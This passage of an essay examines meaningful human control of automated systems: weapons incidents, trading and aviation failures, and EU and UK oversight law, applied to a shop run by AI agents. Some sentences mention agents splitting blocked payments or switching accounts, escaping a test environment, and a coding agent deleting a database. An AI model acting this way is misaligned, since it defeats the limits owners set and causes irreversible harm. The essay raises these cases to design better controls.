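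Baum and colleagues hold that the person who sets the agenda must answer for the results even without being at fault, because they had an opportunity to take precautions. Answering means explaining and justifying what happened, which is different from being guilty. Baum and colleagues consider the objection that this makes people answerable for luck, since two owners with the same agenda may face very different consequences because only one of them had a supplier who went bankrupt. Another objection is that writing an agenda might give people an illusion of control.

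The second objection has some experimental support. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote permission rules in advance blocked less overreach than people who approved every action. The rule writers used a few broad rules and didn't revise them after seeing the results, so the experiment didn't test the full proposal. But nobody has yet shown that a detailed agenda does better, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* is a philosophical account with no experiment.

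### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. In semi-automatic mode an operator approves each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Both men aboard died. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the system classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's signal, wasn't working. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system.

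The inquiry concluded that if the operators had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But an operator who believes a missile is coming has a strong reason not to wait. The inquiry also criticised the system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which covered many types from around the world instead of the threat in Iraq. Narrower criteria might have prevented the false alarm, and the commanders could have set them before the war, without time pressure.

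On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 directive, writes that the system was in automatic mode but its launchers were on standby. An apparent missile appeared on the display, and an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers in case it was real. The system then fired, although nobody had ordered a launch. People were giving orders throughout, but the officer evidently did not expect this order to cause a launch.

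A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot was largely automatic and that operators learned to trust its software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000. It would make about four such mistakes, so about four of the thirteen "missiles" on the operators' displays would be friendly aircraft. The system would be right about 99.99% of aircraft, but operators would be wrong to trust its missile alarms that much.

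John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the incidents for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators need expertise in how the system behaves and fails, and that routine drills do not provide it. Tracing requires this understanding. The crews were present and had authority over the launch, but their displays and training gave them little basis for overriding the machine.

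### Approving targets at volume

The Patriot crews had to judge rare alarms quickly. Officers who approve targets from a long list may not have to judge each one quickly, but they have too many to judge.

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample and found the system right about 90% of the time. Some of the officers said that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

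The army denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Nobody outside the army has been able to verify how long the officers took. The two accounts also partly concern different things, since the officers described what they did and the army described its rules, which could require an independent examination even if officers spent 20 seconds on each case.

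If the officers' account is accurate, the review was weak in what it checked as well as in its length. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them mistakes at the reported error rate. Checking that a target was a man would catch a mistake only when the system had marked a woman. Even ten minutes spent on that check could not show that a man was a civilian. A proper review would need separate evidence of what the man had done. Reviewing all 37,000 names for ten minutes each would take more than 6,000 hours, although Abraham did not report that officers reviewed or attacked everyone on the list.

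Under the usual categories, this arrangement has a human in the loop because a person authorises each strike. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapon systems, and a program that only lists suspects would not obviously count as a weapon system. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive does not set specific testing rules for AI. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That seems right, because a person who chooses only from a list depends on whatever produced it, just as a shop owner depends on the gate that fills their queue.

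In April 2026 the US military approved a new targeting doctrine that looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. Under the doctrine's account, humans initiate actions now, but operations are expected to speed up and future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

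Both statements may be accurate, because the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present. The predicted change would replace prior approval with something closer to a later veto. A missile strike is much harder to reverse than a price change, so the monitoring would have to work before impact. The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines.

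### What carries over to software

Much of this applies to owners of software. They can specify what they want to control, as UNIDIR advised diplomats to do, because controlling an agent's permissions is different from controlling each of its actions. They can also test whether the agent's behaviour follows their reasons. The Patriot cases suggest spending some of the available time on the rules that trigger an alarm, instead of relying on a person to recognise a false alarm in a minute. The accounts of Lavender suggest checking that a review could detect the mistake it is meant to prevent before asking anyone to do thousands of such reviews.

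The moral case for human control of weapons is stronger than any case for having an owner approve prices. Many opponents of autonomous weapons argue that a machine that kills people violates their dignity, because nobody has considered the life it is taking. By this argument, a machine should not decide whom to kill even if it would make fewer mistakes than a soldier. A customer who pays an incorrect price for a kettle suffers no comparable wrong, and if an agent sets prices more accurately than the owner does, that is a good reason to let it. Decisions to dismiss staff or refuse people credit fall between these two cases.

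The law also gives a commander less freedom than a shop owner, who may decide to risk their own stock on an agent they barely supervise. The duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions exist to protect civilians, so a commander can't accept a risk to them in the same way.

Shop owners also usually face less time pressure than weapons crews. In war, an enemy partly sets the pace, and a crew that waits for more information may die. A shop can usually slow its agents down or take a product off sale for an hour, at a cost it can estimate. Owners who say they have no time to review changes have often chosen the pace themselves. Computer security is an exception. If thieves are copying card details from the checkout, every minute of review helps them, so the owner may have to decide in advance which connections an agent can cut without asking.

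## Trading and aviation, where authority is exercised in advance

A trading program can send thousands of orders while a person reads one, and the gap between two airliners flying straight at each other shrinks by a mile in less than four seconds. For decades, stockbrokers and airlines have left the final authority with people, who exercise much of it in advance by setting limits that software enforces and by agreeing whose instruction to follow when two conflict.

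### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a mistake in installing software cost it more than $460 million. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

One of Knight's programs took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody tested whether the function still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal for switching on Power Peg. A technician did not install it on one of the program's eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

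When the market opened at 9:30, the signal started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades for 212 customer orders.

From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. But their monitoring screen raised no alarms, didn't show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly identify the source of the large one.

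Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Knight stayed connected to the market throughout. Understanding the problem was a slow step in the time budget, and Knight had no procedure for disconnecting first and investigating afterwards.

Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second. An enforced limit might have needed to be higher, since the account held several kinds of position. At that rate, a hypothetical limit of $100 million would still have stopped the orders after about 41 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million if losses grew in proportion to the positions.

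### Limits that act before an order leaves

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had introduced in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule requires brokers with direct access to the markets to check orders before sending them. The broker's systems must block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset limit on credit or capital. They must also block orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size is outside set bounds. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

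Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that covered only "processes" because of a drafting error. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

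The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets requirements for each stage of an algorithm's use:

| Stage | What the firm must have | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Tests outside the live system, and limits on products, prices, orders, positions and trading venues | A person chosen by senior management authorises the launch |
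| Before a material change | A review, in more depth for bigger changes | A person chosen by senior management |
| As each order goes out | Limits on its price, value and size, and on the number of messages | Software blocks the order |
| After a preset number of repeated executions | An automatic shutdown | Software stops trading, and a designated employee must restart it |
| During trading | Alerts within five seconds of an event | The trader and an independent risk team respond |
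| In an emergency | A *kill function* that immediately cancels any or all unexecuted orders | Staff with access to it |

The automatic shutdown is the control that Power Peg most obviously needed. It keeps the system off until somebody acts, whereas under a later veto a harmful change continues until somebody acts. A firm can still send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

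ESMA (2017), the EU's financial markets regulator, considers an effective kill function essential, particularly when an algorithm isn't behaving as expected. But a kill function cancels only unexecuted orders. At Knight, it could have stopped the position from growing, but the firm would still have owned what it had already bought. The regulation also requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, since an abrupt stop can do damage too.

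Exchanges provide a second layer of protection if a firm's own controls fail. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to have ways to manage sudden price movements. These rules cover any trading in which a computer sets the details of orders with little or no human involvement, so they apply to an AI agent as well as to a fixed formula.

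### A pause of five seconds

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. A fund manager's program was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. By 2:45 pm it had sold about 35,000 of them, worth $1.9 billion, according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010).

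At 2:45:28, software at the exchange where E-Minis trade detected that a chain of automatic orders was about to push the price down too far, and paused trading. Trading resumed five seconds later, and prices stabilised. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders.

For the pause, the software only had to measure the price. Nobody had to find the cause of the fall and decide what to do, which would have been impossible in five seconds. The fund manager's program didn't respond to the pause. It kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

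CME had an interest in praising its own software, and prices might have recovered without it. But FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

The pause also covered only futures. Many individual shares continued to fall after 2:45, and some briefly traded for a penny. In June, regulators approved a rule that halted trading in a stock for five minutes across all US markets if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). A system of moving price bands has since replaced that rule.

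### 711 warnings and one click

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, creating a $444 billion order. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, one of Citigroup's two UK regulators, explains how much of the order got through.

The trader checked the order's value on the screen, but a data feed was unavailable and the software had substituted a price of −1. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right. A window then opened with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some were *hard blocks*, which traders can't override, but most were *soft blocks*, which they can. The trader overrode all the soft ones with a single click. One of these should have shown the order's total value, but it showed only that the value was unavailable because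 market data was missing. A final window did show the total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Point in the process | Value of the order |
|---|---|
| What the trader intended | $0.058 billion |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| After the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| After the trader's two confirmations | $196 billion |
| After checks by the trading system | $189 billion |
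| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The system was due to sell the shares gradually over the day. As it began, other automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't pass on 284 alerts about their size. Another team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

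The trader's confirmations did not prevent the mistake, but the trader eventually discovered it. Eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader looked at a separate risk screen, expecting a position of about +$1.1 billion, and saw −$0.8 billion and falling. This screen showed independently what the order was doing, whereas the first check had repeated the trader's own number. Cancelling the order took another three and a half minutes and several attempts.

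Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on orders worth more than $4 billion. The FCA found that a limit of this kind in London would have prevented the incident. The limit didn't have to be precise, because $4 billion is about 69 times what the trader intended and less than a hundredth of what they entered. Crude limits work best against very large errors, and this one would not have stopped a smaller mistake, such as an order for $580 million.

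Limits can also become outdated. Citigroup would suspend trading in a share if its price moved by a set percentage. It raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it until after the incident. An owner who loosens a limit in an emergency could give the looser limit an expiry date.

### Two authorities over one aircraft

Under US aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command has final authority over the operation of an aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires. In normal flight, however, pilots follow the instructions of air traffic controllers, who can see where other aircraft are.

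Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of controllers. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when each will be closest. If one might collide with the airliner, TCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one pilot climbs and the other descends. The calculation allows each pilot about five seconds to respond.

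On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued commands for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the conflict, but the commander followed the controller, who then repeated the instruction to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

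The aircraft would probably have avoided the collision if both crews had followed the same authority, whether TCAS or the controller. TCAS would have had one aircraft climb, while the controller's instruction would have left the DHL jet at its original height, about 1,100 feet above the point where the aircraft collided. The controller couldn't correct the conflict because his screen didn't show the TCAS instructions.

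German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian crew's manual treated the controller's instructions as a more important protection than TCAS. The investigators also criticised the air traffic control company, which had left one controller to cover two workstations while maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. So the lack of a clear order of precedence was only part of the cause.

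In 2003 the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. Once a pilot reports doing so, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the danger has passed. TCAS overrides the controller for less than a minute, and only to avoid a collision. Pilots can still refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of approaching ground take priority over TCAS. Pilots keep final authority, but their training settles in advance how to use it when there is no time to compare two instructions.

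### The recognition time that Boeing assumed

A clear order of precedence doesn't help if the crew can't tell what is wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. Pilots could counter it with switches on their controls, but MCAS acted again after five seconds if the sensor reading stayed high. They could also turn off the tail's electric motor with two cut-out switches.

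*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how Boeing had expected pilots to respond if MCAS acted by mistake. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the resulting movement, counter it immediately without exceptional skill or strength, and follow memorised procedures. It therefore rated the hazard "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

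Boeing tested this in a flight simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor failures that could trigger that movement, so the test pilots didn't get the other warnings those failures cause. In the accidents, a faulty sensor also set off speed and altitude alerts and the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column.

The responses of three crews with this fault varied widely:

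- On one Lion Air flight, the captain turned the motor off, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, in October 2018, the crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people aboard died.
- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew apparently used the cut-out switches, but the tail stayed in a nose-down position and they had to keep pulling back. Just before the crash, they seem to have turned the motor on again, and MCAS acted once more. All 157 people aboard died.

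The first crew showed that recovery was possible, but a design that depends on recovery works only if nearly every crew can manage it. The Ethiopian flight also shows that switching off an automatic system may leave its effects in place. The NTSB based its concerns on preliminary findings, and its report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

The NTSB recommended better ways of testing assumptions about how pilots respond. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) notes that Federal Aviation Administration guidance had let manufacturers make these assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several simultaneous alerts. Boeing's redesigned MCAS relies less on pilots recognizing a problem quickly. It compares two sensors, doesn't act if they disagree substantially, and pushes the nose down only once for each high reading.

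A shop owner can make the same mistake as Boeing by practising an emergency stop on a quiet afternoon, with one alarm and no other problems. A more realistic drill would also include failed payments, customer complaints and a sales report that has stopped updating.

### Limits a shop could set

The shop's equivalent of a trading limit might be a rule that no agent can set a price more than 20% below the last one the owner approved. For a £45 kettle, the rule would block any price under £36, including the mistaken £20, even if the shop's record of the kettle's cost was wrong.

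The limit also has to apply over time. If it allowed cuts of up to 10% from the current price, eight successive cuts would take the kettle from £45 to below £20. For the same reason, the EU's price limits and Rule 15c3-5 apply to orders over a period as well as one by one. Limits should also cover all the agents together. If the shop runs ten purchasing agents that can each spend £500 a day, its actual limit is £5,000 a day.

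An automatic stop could take a product off sale when an hour's sales reach three times the usual number. The shop would sometimes lose good sales this way, so the owner should base the threshold on past sales. Only the owner should be able to lift the stop, after seeing why it happened. Without a rule of precedence, the website agent might notice that the product was missing and put it back. The simplest rule is that a stop overrides any instruction to continue, whoever gave it, until the owner lifts it.

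The owner then makes the slower decisions: choosing the limits, deciding whether to restart, and changing limits that stop too much or too little. For this to be meaningful human control, the owner also has to understand and test the limits before anything goes wrong, and that work is easy to postpone.

### Actions that no number measures

Limits work well in trading because the possible harm from an order depends heavily on its size and price, which software can measure before sending it. TCAS has a similarly simple task because it needs only the positions and movements of aircraft. Some AI agent actions, such as payments, discounts and stock orders, are just as easy to check, but others can do great harm even when they look small by every obvious measure.

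A limit on the number of requests would have made no difference at PocketOS, where the agent needed only one to delete the database. A single email can disclose a customer's address, and one added word can reverse an agent's standing instruction. An owner could instead try to limit the effect of requests, for example by capping how many records an agent can delete in a day. That could have helped at PocketOS if the system had counted the records before carrying out the request. It wouldn't help with the email, where the harm depends on what the message says and who receives it.

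For actions like these, an owner can limit what the agent can reach. An agent without access to the backups can't delete them, and one that can write only to existing customers can't send their details to a stranger. But the agent also can't do legitimate work that needs the missing access. Another option is to make a destructive action temporary at first, for example by keeping deleted records for a week. This gives the owner more time to decide, as the pause in E-Mini trading did for traders on a much shorter scale.

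A model can judge actions that neither numerical limits nor restricted access can control, as Anthropic's classifier does. A model and a spending limit can both run automatically before an action takes effect, but the model can misunderstand the action, while a correctly programmed limit blocks every payment above it. It therefore makes sense to use fixed limits wherever the harm is measurable and leave only the remaining actions to the model.

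Unlike Knight's Power Peg program, which repeated a fixed mistake, agents can also work around limits. An agent that meets a blocked payment may look for another way to finish its task, such as splitting the payment in two or using a different account. Agents may even get out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did, so the limits have to be somewhere the agent can't change them. Similarly, EU trading rules already allow only the broker to set or change the limits on orders that clients send through its systems.

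Finally, stopping an agent may not be safe. A pricing agent can usually stop between two price changes without harm, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave some records in both databases and others in neither. Pilots in danger of a collision can't stop either, so TCAS gives them a manoeuvre to fly. An owner who lets agents do such work needs to decide beforehand what an interrupted agent should do, such as finish the current record or restore the old database, and to test that the agent can do it.

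## What the law requires of the person with the last word, and who is blamed

Suppose the shop uses an agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. EU law has few specific rules about who must supervise an agent that prices kettles, but much stricter ones about this agent, because it affects people's chances of a job. The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as *high-risk* and divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it at work (here, the shop).

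### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to supply a system that people can oversee effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, July 2026 version). It lists five things the overseer must be able to do.

The first requirement is that the overseer understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults. If the agent learned from applications for office jobs, the overseer should know that its rankings of forklift drivers may be poor.

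The second is to remain aware of automation bias. This is probably the weakest of the five, because a warning in the manual is not enough to prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, also object that the Act puts this duty on providers, although the context people work in is part of the cause. For example, the provider of a hiring agent doesn't control how much time the shop's manager has to review each application.

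The third is to interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 might mean that an applicant has a 70% chance of doing the job well, or only that they ranked above 70% of the others. In the second case, a weak applicant could score 70 if the others were also weak.

The last two are powers. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system. They must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". An agent that stopped after emailing half of the rejections would not obviously meet that standard.

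The provider has to make all this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors a reviewer must catch or the time spent on each decision. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it does require two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

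The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The shop, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. "Support" could be read to include enough time, but the Act does not define the term.

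It is hard to check whether an overseer can do these things in practice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests don't easily cover effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and that the manager attended a course, but neither fact shows that the manager would notice a bad ranking. The shop could test this by planting a few strong invented applications that the agent has marked as weak, and counting how many of those ratings the manager corrects.

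### When the duties begin, and which agents they leave out

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin for hiring systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

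A system already on the market or in use by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A shop that installed its hiring agent in November 2027 might therefore avoid the duties until the agent's design changed significantly, which may happen soon because vendors often replace the model behind an agent.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Speed and the power to do irreversible damage do not count by themselves, so the duties will usually not apply to the agents that set prices, order stock and edit the website. They would also not apply to a coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. The Omnibus also narrowed the category of "safety components", which now excludes systems meant only for purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance.

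The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes. It exempts people who use AI for "purely personal non-professional activity" from a deployer's duties, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so someone whose agent sorts their private email has no duty under the Act to supervise it. A provider may also conclude that a hiring tool is not high-risk because it does only narrow or administrative work, such as putting applications into date order. This exception does not apply if the tool profiles people.

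Dividing the work among several agents is unlikely to help an owner avoid the high-risk rules. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. If one agent summarised applications, another scored the summaries and a third sent the rejections, the shop would have to consider all three together. The draft isn't binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

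An owner can also take on duties they didn't expect. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The shop's coding agent might make such a change to the hiring agent during routine work, so the gate should always send changes of this kind to the owner.

### When a signature makes a decision human

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, come with safeguards that include a right to human intervention.

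Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives businesses a reason to add a person. If a manager's click were enough to make a rejection count as a human decision, a business could avoid Article 22 without anyone reading the application.

The EU's Court of Justice limited this way out in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring court, a low score led the bank to refuse in almost every case. Without this ruling, the woman would have had no one to get an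 explanation from, because the bank didn't know how the score was made and SCHUFA claimed it hadn't decided anything.

In effect, the judgment is based on what determines a result rather than on who has formal authority over it. The bank had the right to ignore the score, but the score determined the result. For the shop, this means that a ranking could count as the decision even though a manager signs each rejection, and that the company supplying the score may have duties of its own.

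Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as more permissive than the old Article 22, which generally prohibited such decisions. Most solely automated decisions are now lawful if the organisation provides safeguards, which must let people learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and have a human review it. Tighter limits apply where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

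The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the human should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

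They should do this for every person affected, before the decision applies, and the organisation should record how they did it. Designing the system doesn't count, and neither do occasional spot checks, because some people's cases then go unchecked.

A process can easily fail this test, as the ICO's work with employers shows. Most of the employers believed that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that many decisions were automated in practice. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a case study in which a tool marks applicants green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject each applicant.

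Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people apply to the shop and the agent marks 30 applications green, 60 amber and 210 red. At five minutes each, reading all of them takes 25 hours, while reading only the green and amber ones takes seven and a half. A manager with one working day will read those 90 and reject the other 210 applicants after barely looking at their applications. Under the ICO's test, the manager has made 90 human decisions and 210 automated ones.

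In Britain, instead of finding another 17 and a half hours, the shop can accept that the 210 decisions are automated and give those applicants the safeguards. The manager can then spend time on those who ask for a review because they think the agent judged them wrongly. This seems better than a signature that hides what happened, though it depends on rejected applicants knowing their rights and using them.

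A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, just as doctors may be right to override most drug alerts. In 2019 the ICO advised organisations to look for reviewers who both routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). A short written reason for each decision would help to show that the reviewer had assessed it, although a tired manager can copy and paste reasons.

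Under the British test, setting careful limits, testing them and sampling the results do not count as involvement in a particular decision, even though an owner who does all this may control an agent more effectively than one who clicks through every case. This makes sense because the rules protect the applicant. An owner can accept a 2% error rate across 300 applications, but someone rejected by mistake wants a person to have considered their application.

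A fixed rule that a human wrote may be different. In the ICO's example, a business decides which payment cards to accept and software applies that choice without evaluating anyone, so the human made the decision. Most of the shop's automated changes fall outside these legal rules for a simpler reason, which is that a new price for a kettle isn't a decision about a person. A price that an agent chose for one customer based on her browsing history might be such a decision, and the ICO mentions dynamic pricing among the things that can significantly affect people's choices.

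### Whether oversight rules ask too much

Ben Green thinks laws like these rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world that gave people a role in overseeing government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and have trouble telling one from the other. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm because an official will check it, then blame the official when the algorithm goes wrong.

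Green would put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

Anthropic's trial supports the first criticism, but people did much better in the experiments where harmful requests were common or the prompt gave the relevant history. How well human oversight works therefore depends heavily on how it is arranged, and a law that simply requires a human does not distinguish good arrangements from bad ones.

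Sterz and colleagues offer a way to make that distinction. They argue that oversight is effective when the overseer meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: they can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the system and the situation.
- *Self-control*: they can act on their own judgment, which fatigue, for example, can undermine.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to prevent the harm that they are there to prevent.

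The shop's hiring manager has causal power, because a click can rescue any applicant. The manager has little epistemic access to the 210 reds, having read almost nothing. The manager's self-control is doubtful by the end of a long day. The manager's intentions may also be wrong for the job, if the owner praises people for filling vacancies quickly and nobody hears about the good applicants who were turned away. Article 14 covers power, knowledge and partly self-control, but its five abilities leave out motives.

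The four conditions answer Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but only where someone has secured all four. They don't answer his point about legitimacy, because a company can list the conditions in a policy as easily as it can appoint a human. The two views are compatible if the company must meet the conditions and, as Green demands, give evidence that it has. Planted test cases would be such evidence. His demand for public approval suits a government better than a shop, because citizens can't take their business elsewhere.

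### The driver in Tempe

Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. On this view, a person without power, knowledge or self-control can't do the job properly and doesn't deserve full blame for failing, but in practice such people often get the blame.

In a complicated automated system, responsibility stays with the human operator after much of the control has moved to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

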